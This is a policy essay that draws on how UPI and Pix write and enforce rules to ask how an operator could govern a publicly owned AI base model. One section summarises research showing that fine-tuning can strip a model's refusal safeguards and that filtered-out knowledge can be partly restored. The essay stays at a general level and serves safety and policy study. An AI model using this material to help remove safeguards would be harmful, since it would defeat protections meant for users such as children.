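# Lessons from UPI and Pix for governing a publicly owned AI base model

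## How UPI and Pix work and who runs them

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) in India and Pix in Brazil are shared networks that move money between accounts within seconds, at any hour of any day. Each has a single central operator that runs the network and sets its rules, while banks and private firms use the network to build the services that people see on their phones. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) has run UPI since the system launched in 2016. Brazil's central bank, the Banco Central do Brasil (BCB), runs Pix, which opened fully to the public in November 2020.

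UPI handled 48 percent of the world's real-time payments in 2024 and Pix handled 15 percent, according to Mukherjee and Arkalji's *Digital Public Infrastructure and the Future of Digital Payments* (2026). In November 2026, UPI carried 24.72 billion payments, 21 percent more than a year earlier, with a total value of Rs 31.13 trillion, according to NPCI data in IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). UPI accounted for 86.7 percent of all payment transactions in India by number in the first half of 2026, a central bank figure reported in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes in H1* (2026).

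Pix carried 79.8 billion payments worth R$35.3 trillion in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025). About 148 million people, or roughly 86 percent of Brazilians over 14, sent or received a Pix payment that December. Most payments were small. The median was R$36, though the mean was about R$440. The central bank thinks Pix now does much of what cash used to do.

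### One UPI payment

A participant is a bank or payment firm that connects to the system. PhonePe and Google Pay, which together carried 79 percent of UPI payments in May 2026 according to Outlook Business, are third-party apps rather than participants. They are not banks, and they reach UPI only through one. The bank that connects an app is its sponsor bank (NPCI calls it a "PSP bank", for payment service provider). NPCI makes the sponsor bank responsible for registering the app's users, for the security of the app's systems and for having those systems audited.

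Setu's *UPI 102*, an explainer from an Indian financial technology firm, follows a payment from Alice, who uses PhonePe, to Bob, who uses Google Pay. PhonePe's sponsor bank in the example is ICICI Bank and Google Pay's is Axis Bank. Alice and Bob may well keep their money at two other banks, so one payment can involve two apps and four banks. It runs like this:

1. Alice chooses Bob's UPI ID, an address that works much like an email address, then enters an amount and her PIN. PhonePe passes the request to ICICI Bank. NPCI has no payment request in front of it yet.
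2. ICICI Bank sends the request to NPCI's switch, the system that routes messages between banks. NPCI now sees the amount, the two addresses and the bank that sent the request.
3. NPCI asks Axis Bank to translate Bob's UPI ID into account details, and so learns where the money has to go.
4. NPCI asks the bank that holds Alice's account to take the money out. That bank checks her PIN and her balance, debits her and reports back to NPCI.
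5. NPCI asks the bank that holds Bob's account to add the money. NPCI sees the result.
6. NPCI notifies both apps through their sponsor banks. Bob can spend the money at once.

NPCI therefore sees every message from the second step on, but not what happened before that, such as what Alice saw on PhonePe's screen or whether a stranger on the phone was telling her what to type.

At the end of the sixth step, Alice's balance has gone down and Bob's has gone up, but their banks have not paid each other. In UPI, that transfer between the banks, called settlement, happens afterwards. Under NPCI's *UPI Settlement Process*, NPCI works out what each bank owes the others and what they owe it, then debits or credits only the difference in the bank's account at the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank. If one bank's customers have sent Rs 10 million to another's and received Rs 7 million back,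 the first bank pays Rs 3 million. Each bank has to keep enough in its RBI account to cover the net amount it owes.

### One Pix payment

In Brazil, people usually pay through their own institution's app. Firms that only start payments, without holding the customer's account, are the nearest Brazilian equivalent of PhonePe. They began 64.5 million Pix payments in 2025, fewer than one in a thousand. Private firms that want to compete with the banks mostly join Pix as participants. Payment institutions, which hold customers' money without being banks, sent half of all Pix payments that year.

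A direct participant in Pix settles payments from its own account at the BCB. An indirect participant has no such account and contracts with a direct participant to settle on its behalf. At the end of 2025 Pix had 926 direct and indirect participants combined.

The BCB runs two central systems. DICT is a directory that links Pix keys (phone numbers, tax numbers, email addresses or random codes) to accounts and stores fraud markings. SPI, the Sistema de Pagamentos Instantâneos, settles the payments. The steps below condense the much longer sequence in the BCB's *Manual de Fluxos do Processo de Efetivação do Pix*. In this example, Ana is paying Bruno, and they bank with different direct participants.

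1. Ana types Bruno's phone number into her bank's app. Her bank sends this key to DICT, so the BCB sees which bank is asking about which key.
2. DICT returns Bruno's details. Ana's bank shows them to her, and she confirms that he is the person she means to pay.
3. Ana's bank blocks the amount in her account and asks SPI to make the transfer. The BCB now sees the amount and the institutions on both sides.
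4. SPI blocks the same amount in the account that Ana's bank holds at the BCB.
5. SPI sends the details to Bruno's bank, which checks his account, enters a provisional credit and tells SPI to go ahead.
6. SPI moves the money from one bank's account to the other's. This is settlement, and it is final.
7. SPI confirms the transfer to both banks. Bruno's bank makes his credit definite, Ana's bank turns the block on her money into a debit, and each tells its customer.

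The BCB's target is to settle half of ordinary payments within 2.8 seconds and 99 percent within 4.6. If Ana's bank were an indirect participant, its messages would pass through the direct participant that settles for it. They would still name both firms, so the BCB could tell whose customer was paying. If Ana typed in Bruno's bank details instead of a key, her bank could skip DICT. Payers typed in bank details for about 12 percent of payments in 2025.

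### What the central system can refuse

In Pix, the banks settle with each other before Bruno's credit becomes final. If the sending institution's account at the BCB is short, SPI automatically rejects the payment without queueing it or allowing an overdraft, as Banco Central do Brasil's *Princípios para Infraestruturas do Mercado Financeiro* (2026) explains. This means nobody has to recover the money later.

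The BCB can enforce other conditions in the same way. In September 2025 it set a limit of R$15,000 per payment for participants that it had not licensed and for those that connect through an outside technology provider. SPI rejects larger payments, so the BCB can enforce a rule like this without inspectors or fines.

NPCI can block a payment earlier, at the switch. If NPCI does not pass a request on, the bank that holds Alice's account normally never receives it and so does not debit her. Oracle's *India Unified Payments Interface-UPI*, a guide to software for banks that connect to the switch, describes an exception. When the payer's sponsor bank also holds the payer's account, it debits the account first and then sends NPCI a request that it has already approved. If NPCI refuses that request, the payment still does not reach Bob, but the bank must reverse the debit.

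SPI can check an amount against a balance or a limit in a fraction of a second, but the payment message doesn't show whether Ana is paying a plumber or a swindler posing as one. The BCB left that judgement to the participants, who know the customers. Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto 217/2020–BCB* (2020), the proposal that created Pix, requires the payer's institution to reject a payment that it suspects of fraud or has good grounds to link to money laundering. The recipient's institution must reject a payment if it has a well-founded suspicion of fraud.

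Not every Pix payment goes through SPI. If Ana and Bruno have accounts at the same institution, that institution debits one account and credits the other on its own books. Similarly, when two indirect participants settle through the same direct participant, that participant adjusts its internal balances. The BCB counted 63.4 billion Pix payments in 2024 and reported that SPI settled a little over 56 billion that year, which suggests that roughly a tenth settled outside SPI. The Pix rules still bind the institutions in these cases, but SPI cannot stop such a payment as it happens.

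### Who owns and regulates each system

NPCI, a not-for-profit company owned by banks, owns and operates UPI. According to NPCI's *Guide to On-boarding and Off-boarding*, the RBI and the Indian Banks' Association, the banks' trade body, set up the company under a 2007 payments law to run India's retail payment systems. NPCI also writes UPI's rules, sets every participant's liabilities, approves each bank and third-party app that joins, and can audit them. The RBI oversees NPCI and holds the accounts that banks use to settle payments. UPI therefore serves a public purpose under public oversight, but the state does not own it.

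Pix belongs entirely to the state. The BCB created it, writes its rules, runs both SPI and DICT, and supervises the firms that take part. The opening page of the BCB's 2026 disclosure on SPI lists it as both the operator of the system and the authority that regulates and oversees it, which creates an obvious potential for conflict. The BCB is not a ministry, and the president of Brazil appoints its directors for fixed terms with the Senate's approval. The federal audit court can examine its work. To recover its costs, the BCB charges direct participants one centavo for every ten payments received, and the national Treasury would ultimately bear any unexpected loss.

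These differences affect what we can learn from each system about governing a publicly owned AI base model, a general-purpose model that other firms adapt or build products on. A government agency that owned such a model and wrote the rules for its use would be in roughly the same position as the BCB. Its rules could have the force of regulation, taxpayers would bear the losses, and it would have no separate regulator above it unless the law created one. If the government instead chartered a company to run the model, perhaps with the firms that build on it as shareholders, and put a regulator over it, NPCI would be the closer precedent.

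Pix is the closer match to a publicly owned model on ownership alone. But the firms that build on a public model would be more like PhonePe than a Brazilian bank. They would deal with the public every day on infrastructure that someone else runs, and many would hold no licence from any regulator. India has far more experience of governing firms in that position. Neither system is a full precedent by itself, and UPI's experience with controlling private apps does not show how a state behaves as an owner.

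NPCI and the BCB can write rules, decide who connects, and in many cases stop a payment that breaks the rules before any money moves. Could the operator of a publicly owned base model do the same with alignment constraints, which are rules for how the model, or a product built on it, must or must not behave? If a private company used the model to build a homework tutor for children, the operator would need some way to set terms for the tutor, check whether the company followed them, and act if it did not.

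## What a public base model is and where its operator can enforce rules

A base model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus software for running it. A builder is a firm or public body that makes a product using the model. Many builders also fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on their own examples to change how it behaves.

Suppose the homework tutor is for children aged nine to fourteen. The company that builds it could get the government's model in two ways.

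With hosted access, the model stays on the operator's computers. When a child types a question about fractions into a company's app, the app adds its own instructions, such as a reminder to explain the method, and sends everything to the operator. The operator runs the model and sends back an answer for the app to show the child. Every question passes through the operator, much as a payment between two banks on UPI passes through NPCI's switch.

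With open weights, the operator publishes the model file. The company downloads it, fine-tunes it on worked maths lessons and runs the result on its own servers, or on school laptops with no internet connection. The two tutors might look identical to the child, but after the download the operator cannot see how the model is used.

### Public models in late 2026

Switzerland's Apertus is probably the closest thing to a publicly owned base model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and train it on the centre's Alps computer, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The current version came out on 24 July 2026 with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Apertus is open source in the full sense because the universities publish the weights, the training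 code and the means to reconstruct the training data, while many "open" models offer only the weights.

The Apache 2.0 licence on Apertus allows research and commercial use. To download version 1.5, builders must log in to the model-sharing site Hugging Face and accept conditions, according to Hack Apertus, a series of Swiss programming contests. Under the Swiss National AI Institute's *Apertus LLM Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), builders agree to cover the two universities against claims arising from their use of the model, and accept their own legal responsibility for personal data. The policy also provides for a regularly updated file to filter out personal data that people have asked the universities to delete. The page for the first release, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, strongly advises builders to download this filter every six months, but adds that there isn't one yet. These terms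 deal with liability and privacy, and none would stop a homework tutor built on Apertus from writing a child's essay.

Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions. He can only give minimum figures, whereas the BCB can count Pix participants exactly because nobody can join without its approval.

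India has put public money into many models at once. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme with a budget of about Rs 104 billion, subsidises computing power and backs teams that train models. By July 2026 the government had picked 20 proposals for support, including models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from the start-up Sarvam AI and a multilingual family from the BharatGen project (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Two more releases followed in November, one at the start of the month (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models*, 2026) and one on the 26th. In the second, the government launched Chariot-1, a language model and a speech generator that Chariot Artificial Intelligence had trained from scratch in India (Prokerala, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

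A government that funds a model does not automatically become its operator. If Sarvam runs the servers and writes the terms for its models, Sarvam decides what a tutoring company may do with them, and the government has only the powers it wrote into the funding agreement. Before it hands over the money, a state that wants to set alignment constraints through such a programme has to settle who will operate the model and what powers the state will have.

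European universities and companies built the EuroLLM models with EU support and released them under the same Apache licence as Apertus. The 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM averaged 62.8 percent on the general language tests that Swiss AI lists, compared with 65.8 percent for the smaller of the first two Apertus models. Brazil's AI plan for 2024–2028 puts significant funding into a "sovereign cloud" and larger supercomputers, according to *How DPI Determines the Shape of Sovereign AI*, an article from Mondato, a digital finance consultancy. These would give Brazil the means to train and host a public model. For now, Switzerland is a more useful example of how to own a model than Brazil, even though Brazil owns its payment system outright.

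### The argument from UPI, and its critics

Chidambaran Iyer, an economist at the Centre for Development Studies in Kerala, makes the fullest case for a public base model in Policy Circle's *Public AI infrastructure can give India its next UPI moment*. Iyer argues that AI will matter to nearly every kind of work, so a country whose workers can get it only through foreign companies is in a weak position. Iyer concludes that the state should pay for one capable model, as it paid for other shared systems, and let private firms adapt it to particular industries, languages and regions. Iyer expects this to lower prices, reduce the power of the dominant platforms and bring benefits larger than the cost to the budget.

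Iyer's two precedents are UPI and C-DOT, a government laboratory that designed a cheap, rugged telephone exchange in the 1980s and transferred the technology to several Indian manufacturers, whose competition brought prices down. Iyer draws much the same lesson from both, but they are opposites for enforcing rules. C-DOT gave out a design, which is close to releasing open weights, and exchanges built to that design can connect calls without C-DOT. NPCI runs UPI as a service, which is close to hosted access, so every app depends on NPCI to make a UPI payment.

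Others make the same comparison. Asianet Newsable reported that AI4India, a non-governmental group, wants India to copy UPI's division of labour, with the state funding computing power and language data while private firms build applications. In *Why AI needs digital public infrastructure to deliver for citizens*, Larson, Pande and Chatterjee call for a shared public "AI backbone" with consent, auditing and accountability built into how it runs. All three work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises governments. According to CyberInsider, Imanol Schlag, the technical lead of Switzerland's Apertus, has compared the model to utilities and transport.

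National independence is a large part of the appeal. In November 2026, Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). Sarvam sells Indian models, so Raghavan has a commercial interest in the argument. Two days later, Bordoloi asked in the headline of *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (2026) whether India had "missed the AI bus", though Bordoloi's own view was fairly optimistic.

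The critics' best point, made by Mondato, is that payment systems carry out fixed rules, whereas a model's outputs are probabilistic and often hard to interpret. When SPI checks a payment against a limit, it gets the same result every time. Deciding whether a tutor's reply explains an essay or writes it takes judgement, and any automatic check will sometimes be wrong. Rules are still possible, but the operator of a model will have to expect errors that the operator of a payment switch never sees.

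Paying for a public model is another difficulty. Mondato argues that digital public infrastructure becomes more cost-efficient as more people use it, while the costs of AI infrastructure keep growing with scale. Iyer accepts that computing power is the main constraint and that a public model needs funding for repeated training runs, not just one.

Quality is also a problem. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus heavily, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched, though Artificialy still often prefers it for translation between Switzerland's national languages. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions, had not yet used it in any client project. Schlag says Apertus isn't meant to compete with the leading private models. That is a reasonable position for a research project but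 a harder one for an operator that hopes to govern an industry, because a tutor company that dislikes the rules or the quality can use another model. UPI has less of this problem because Alice needs Bob's bank to be on the same network as hers, while a tutor company gains little from other builders using the same model.

### Six places to enforce a rule

An operator can try to control what builders do at six points, from the text it trains the model on to national law.

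| Control point | What the operator can see | What it can refuse | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every document in the collection | Documents on unwanted subjects | Nothing from a finished model, short of training a new one |
| Trained model | Results of its own tests | Release of a model that fails | Its own hosted copy |
| Hosted access | Each request and answer, and the account behind it | A single request, or a builder | Access, immediately |
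| Hosted fine-tuning | The builder's examples and the resulting model | A set of examples, or a model that fails tests | The fine-tuned model, if the builder has no copy |
| Licence terms | Who accepted them, and what builders publish or report | A download from its own site | Legal permission, though not the file |
| Law | What builders must disclose to it | Whatever powers the law gives it | A product from the legal market, usually through a regulator or court |

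The operator's choices about training data and the model itself affect every builder, whether or not they download the weights. The Apertus team, for example, leaves websites out of its training data if their owners have opted out. The operator can't tailor these choices to particular builders, because it makes them before it knows who the builders are.

Before release, the operator can test the model and hold it back if it fails. For open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends also testing versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, because a user will eventually make one. Few developers report doing so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names only one leading open-weight model whose developer had published such tests before release, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

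Hosted access gives the operator by far the most control. It could refuse a request in the middle of a child's session, limit how many questions the company sends, or close the company's account the same day. It can also fix a flaw in the model for every hosted builder at once. The operator would see much more than NPCI does, since NPCI sees payment amounts and addresses, while a model's host can read what a child types. That helps the operator check whether builders follow its rules, but it is also a serious privacy problem.

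Even so, the operator would not see the whole product. The company could edit an answer before showing it to the child, or send awkward questions to another model. Tse and colleagues note that even closed-model companies, which host everything themselves, have only a narrow view of what happens downstream.

These powers also belong to whoever runs the servers, who need not be the model's owner. Public AI, Swisscom and the Swiss technology company Proton all offer Apertus through their own services. A year after the model's launch, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reported that the arrangement with Proton gave the Apertus researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. A government that wants NPCI's position would have to run the hosting service itself, or write its rules into contracts with the firms that do.

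A hosted fine-tuning service sits between hosted access and open weights. The tutor company uploads its maths lessons, the operator trains a version of the model on them, and the company uses that version over the internet. Sarvam announced a commercial platform for building, fine-tuning and deploying models in July 2026, according to ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). A public operator could inspect the lessons, test the fine-tuned tutor before switching it on and remove it later. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning services can override a model's safeguards even when the weights never leave the host. The training examples that cause this may look harmless, so the tests matter more than the inspection.

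Licence terms depend on builders being willing to obey them or afraid of being sued. When a builder logs in to accept the conditions for Apertus, the operator can learn which account took a copy, but someone who gets the file from a colleague may never see the page with those conditions. Some developers ask for more than Apertus's Swiss developers do. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI attached a restrictive licence to its Kimi K3 model, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Part of the open-source community dislikes any conditions on use. In the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Apertus: Swiss Open Source LLM*, a contributor who had welcomed the model later noted, with a frowning face, that it had an acceptable use policy.

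A licence would probably work fairly well against the tutor company, which can be identified and has a bank account and parents as customers. It would do little about an anonymous person who uploads an altered copy of the model.

### What the law asks of a builder who changes the model

The law can bind a builder that never accepted a licence. The European Union's AI Act places the main duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", normally the body that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers must document the model, give information to the firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

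According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a builder that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it has to document what it changed and what new data it used. The law firm Freshfields explains that the underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the one-third figure is an indicator of this. If the builder can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ computing operations for models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) and a third of 10²³ for the rest. This all comes from Commission guidelines, which do not bind the Court of Justice.

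Very few builders will come near the threshold. The first 70-billion-parameter Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Further training of the same model takes roughly the same compute per token, so the tutor company would have to fine-tune on about 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. A large collection of maths lessons might contain 100 million, one fifty-thousandth of that. The company would still have whatever duties the Act gives to makers of AI products, but not those of a model provider.

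The operator, as provider, may have lighter duties too. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from documenting them for the authorities and for builders, unless the model counts as a systemic risk. The exemption requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely, so an operator that added strict conditions to protect children could lose the exemption. Losing it would matter little to a public body that planned to publish the documents anyway, but it shows that European law treats open release and tight licence terms as alternatives.

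### A downloaded copy runs without permission

If NPCI disconnects a payment app, the app still opens on Alice's phone but can't make UPI payments. The app's software can't make a payment by itself, because her money is an entry in a bank's books and the banks act on messages that come through NPCI. Brazil's central bank has similar power over Pix participants because it controls settlement.

Once the tutor company has downloaded the model, it can answer a question about fractions without the operator. If the operator bans the company and revokes its licence, the company's servers will still produce answers. To stop them, someone has to go to court or persuade the company's hosting provider or the app stores to act. The operator's inability to cut off a banned company is the main difference between a base model and UPI or Pix, but it applies only to the downloaded version of the tutor.

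The operator's limited control over an open-weight model affects repairs as well as punishments. Each builder chooses whether to install a corrected version, and Tse and colleagues see no guarantee that builders will. They describe ways to partly track downloaded models, such as hidden marks in the weights or in the text a model produces, and checks on altered versions that people share publicly. The marks are harder to maintain once users have the weights. An operator that starts with a closed model can open it later, but it cannot reverse an open release.

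There are still good reasons to release the weights, and several are also reasons people give for wanting a public model. Outside researchers can look for faults. The EPFL AI Center reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without relying on a commercial provider. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages. A school might well prefer to run a tutor on its own machines so that children's questions stay there. Hosted access gives the operator the most control, but it would send those questions to a government server.

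An operator can open up a model in stages. The Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, though Z.AI staff helped write their framework. A public operator could similarly host its model for a year, learn what builders do with it, and then decide which version, if any, to release.

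### How far safeguards survive fine-tuning

If the operator releases the weights, the only technical protection left is what it has trained into the model, and most of that is weak. Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but users can disable this by retraining it on harmful examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This often takes very little retraining. The report also says that researchers still struggle to measure how robust a safeguard is, so a model's safeguards may be weaker than its test results suggest.

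Builders can also do this by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. If the tutor company fine-tunes the model on thousands of complete solutions to maths problems, the model may well learn to hand over complete solutions, which is easy to foresee. It may also become less careful when a child mentions wanting to hurt herself, which the company might not think to check. Fine-tuning on this scale is far below the EU's one-third threshold.

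Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start has looked more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats this result in its advice on open-weight models.

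The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in a question or through a search tool. In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues) challenged the main finding. Rosati and colleagues briefly trained two *Deep Ignorance* models, one filtered and one unfiltered, on biology questions of the kind the filter was meant to guard against. The unfiltered model scored 68.9 percent and the filtered one 58.5 percent. With a preparatory step that took little compute and left its existing answers unchanged, the filtered model scored 69.3 percent. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering.

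That conclusion seems somewhat too strong for the evidence. On questions that neither model had trained on, the filtered model scored 54 percent after the same step and the unfiltered one 60 percent. With only three runs of each, the gap could be real or due to chance. The test was also short, with 293 steps compared with 10,000 in the original work. Rosati and colleagues do establish that part of the apparent resistance came from how the model's numbers happened to be arranged, so an operator shouldn't treat filtering as a guarantee.

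Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, suggests another limit. Before the open release, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the later stages of training. It then tested how well two versions of the model could attack real software. The version trained on the material succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version on 81 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had managed 33.3 percent. Removing the material lowered the score by about a tenth, while other improvements in training had more than doubled it.

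These figures compare two versions of a model as their developer made them, so they do not measure how quickly a user could train the lost skill back in. They do suggest that some abilities are hard to leave out. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the hacking skill had grown alongside general training on code, without Moonshot setting out to teach it. A model that understands software well enough to repair it will also know a good deal about breaking it. Knowledge of particular pathogens is probably easier to separate from the rest of biology, and O'Brien and colleagues, unlike Moonshot, also filtered from the start of training.

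An operator could filter documents on biological weapons out of the training data without making a children's homework tutor worse. But no filter will produce a tutor that explains essays and declines to write them, because a model that can explain how to write a good essay can also write one. That constraint has to come from later training, from the instructions that the app sends with each question, or from a check on the answers. The operator can control or at least inspect all of these in the hosted version, but the company controls them all in the downloaded version.

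## How the payment operators write rules and check compliance

### The two rulebooks

Central Bank of Brazil's *Resolution BCB 1* (2020) created Pix in a few pages and attached a much longer regulation that sets out what participants must do. The regulation makes twelve manuals part of the rules, including one on how long each step may take, one on what users must see on their screens, and one on how DICT works. The BCB's board votes on changes to the regulation, while its departments can issue normative instructions, which settle details such as value limits and the data that firms must send.

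A single change can require revisions at every layer of the rules. In August 2025 the BCB decided to trace stolen money beyond the first account that receives it. This took a resolution to amend the regulation, an instruction on data, two more instructions to introduce new versions of the timing and DICT manuals, and a revision of the manual on screens. In 2025 the BCB amended the regulation and its normative instructions seven times each, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *27ª Reunião Plenária* (2025). It also released five new versions of the technical interface to DICT. A small firm would need someone just to keep up with the changes. In a note on merging its separate security manuals, Banco Central do Brasil (2026) accepted that scattered documents had made the rules harder for participants to understand.

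UPI's base document is a set of procedural guidelines covering the roles and liabilities of banks and apps. NPCI adds to it through numbered circulars addressed to UPI's member banks, and a sponsor bank has to make sure that its apps comply. Finding the current rule on a subject means reading the guidelines together with years of circulars.

Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto 105/2025–BCB* (2025), a director's proposal for the August changes, describes the Pix regulation as essentially a contract rather than a binding regulatory act. On that view, the central bank can amend it without the impact assessment that Brazilian federal bodies must normally complete before issuing rules of general interest. This suits an operator that wants to move quickly, but the argument is a little strained because institutions with more than 500,000 active customer accounts generally have to join Pix and so cannot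 refuse the contract.

### Rules that the central system enforces

Some rules need no inspector because the central system rejects whatever breaks them, as SPI does with payments above the R$15,000 limit. DICT limits key lookups in a similar way, because anyone with unlimited lookups could enter thousands of tax numbers and collect the names behind them. It gives each user and each participant a "bucket" of tokens that refills over time. A lookup that does not lead to a payment uses up tokens, and DICT stops answering when the bucket is empty, which will soon happen to someone harvesting names but never to Ana. According to the change log in Banco Central do Brasil's *Instrução Normativa BCB nº 766* (2026), a 2021 revision gave users a bucket of 1,000 tokens for tax numbers and random keys.

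An operator can also publish a rule first and enforce it in software later. In March 2024 NPCI told UPI firms to use only letters and digits in the ID that labels each transaction. Most complied but some did not, so from February 2025 NPCI's switch declined any payment whose ID contained a special character. The BCB planned a similar step for early 2026, when SPI was to begin checking automatically for breaches of some rules already in force, and it promised to warn the market first. This order gives firms time to fix their systems and lets the operator find out who would be cut off before it starts refusing messages.

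### Rules checked from records

When Alice checks her bank balance in PhonePe, the app sends a request through NPCI to her bank, although no money moves. Millions of these requests can slow payments. In May 2025, weeks after a surge of status requests had contributed to a UPI outage, NPCI issued a circular limiting such requests. From August, each app could make at most 50 balance checks per customer in 24 hours, and 25 requests for the list of accounts linked to the customer's phone number. NPCI also restricted the requests that apps could send at busy times without the customer asking.

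NPCI made the sponsor banks responsible for keeping their apps within the limits and asked them for a written undertaking. It can also check compliance itself, because the requests pass through its switch and it can count them afterwards.

Records are less useful when they depend on what firms choose to report. Pix participants must attach a particular code to payments that customers make by tapping a phone, partly so that the BCB can monitor fraud by payment method. In December 2025 the BCB said that the reported number of these payments was too low. SPI can reject a code that doesn't exist, but it can't detect when a participant gives a tap payment a different valid code.

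### Rules about what users see

Pix participants that hold accounts for individuals must offer Pix in their main phone app, defined as the one with the most users, so a bank can't offer it only in an app that few people use. In India, a 2025 circular requires UPI apps to show the payer the recipient's name as recorded by the recipient's bank, not a nickname. NPCI can't see the payer's screen, so someone has to open the app to check that it complies.

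A screen can also meet the rules and still work badly. Since 1 October 2025, banks and payment firms in Brazil have had to let individuals dispute a Pix payment inside the app. Disputes rose from an average of 1.3 million a month between January and August to 3.4 million in November. The share that institutions rejected rose from 72 to 87 percent, and they accepted slightly fewer than before. Perhaps many people used the new button for ordinary quarrels with shops, which the return mechanism does not cover.

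The Banco Central do Brasil (BCB) then asked selected institutions how they had built the dispute screens and what should change, according to its *28ª Reunião Plenária* (2026). It told them that this was not a compliance check, which was sensible because a firm that expects a penalty has little reason to describe its own mistakes.

### "Suspicion" and "well-founded suspicion"

Pix's fraud rule is the hardest to check because it depends on how certain an institution is. If the payer's or recipient's institution has a "well-founded suspicion" of fraud, it must reject the payment. If the payer's institution has only a "suspicion", it may hold the payment for up to 30 minutes between 8 am and 8 pm on working days, and for up to 60 minutes at other times. If the recipient's institution has only a "suspicion", it must block the money as a precaution.

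Suppose Ana, who rarely sends anyone more than R$200, pays R$3,000 at eleven at night to an account that opened last week. Her bank could call this well-founded suspicion and refuse the payment, or call it suspicion and hold the payment for an hour. It could also decide that she is paying the deposit on a flat and let the payment through. If the recipient then turned out to be a swindler, the BCB would struggle to prove that the bank had broken the rule.

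On 2 October 2025, the BCB told the Pix Forum, its advisory committee on Pix, that neither term had an objective criterion. The slides, Banco Central do Brasil's *26ª Reunião Plenária* (2025), list this as a problem. The BCB promised a normative instruction to fix it, with help from the industry, and listed the work as a priority for the last quarter of that year.

The work is still unfinished. By December the BCB had moved it to 2026, and in March 2026 it described the discussions as initial and scheduled the criteria for the second half of the year. The BCB did amend the Pix rules in September, and O Dia's *BC altera regras do Pix e reforça medidas contra fraudes* (2026) listed fraud suspicion among the subjects. *Pix terá novas regras para fraudes, cobrança híbrida e contas-salário* (Peduzzi, 2026) reported that the same package covered salary accounts and bills that customers can pay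 in two ways.

The package did not supply the missing minimum criteria. On 26 November 2026, the BCB presented its plans for 2027, which included defining minimum criteria for rejecting payments and blocking money, according to Jornal de Uberaba's *Pix terá novas regras de segurança e melhorias em 2027* (2026). *BC planeja agenda de segurança do Pix com melhorias em bloqueio* (Shinohara, 2026) also described the criteria as still to be developed. Nearly fourteen months after the BCB named the problem, firms still had to reject some payments but had no common test for deciding which ones.

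Meanwhile, firms mostly decide for themselves which factors to consider. In September 2025, Banco Central do Brasil added a clause to its rules, still there in August 2026, that requires each institution to include factors of its own choosing when it assesses well-founded suspicion. This makes some sense because banks know their customers, and if the rules published a threshold of, say, R$2,500, swindlers would learn to ask for R$2,400. But it also leaves honest firms unsure whether they comply and gives careless ones an excuse.

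The BCB's handling of fraud reports suggests a way to supervise banks' judgement without fully defining it. When a victim's bank reports a fraud through DICT, the recipient's bank can accept the report and mark its customer as a fraudster, or refuse it. In 2025 the Forum's security group proposed minimum criteria for marking a customer. The BCB rejected these but accepted a proposal to require banks to give a technical justification whenever they refuse a report. The BCB could then compare a bank's reasons with those of other banks and investigate any that make no sense.

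The BCB is also developing an indicator that would estimate, in real time, the probability that each Pix payment is fraudulent. Institutions could use the estimate when deciding whether to let a payment through, but the decision would still be theirs. The indicator might narrow the differences between banks, and it would let the BCB ask a bank why it had ignored a very high score.

A rule that the homework tutor must not do the child's work for her would be of this sort. The BCB's experience suggests that the operator of a public model should expect to spend years on the definition and should have a way to review decisions in the meantime.

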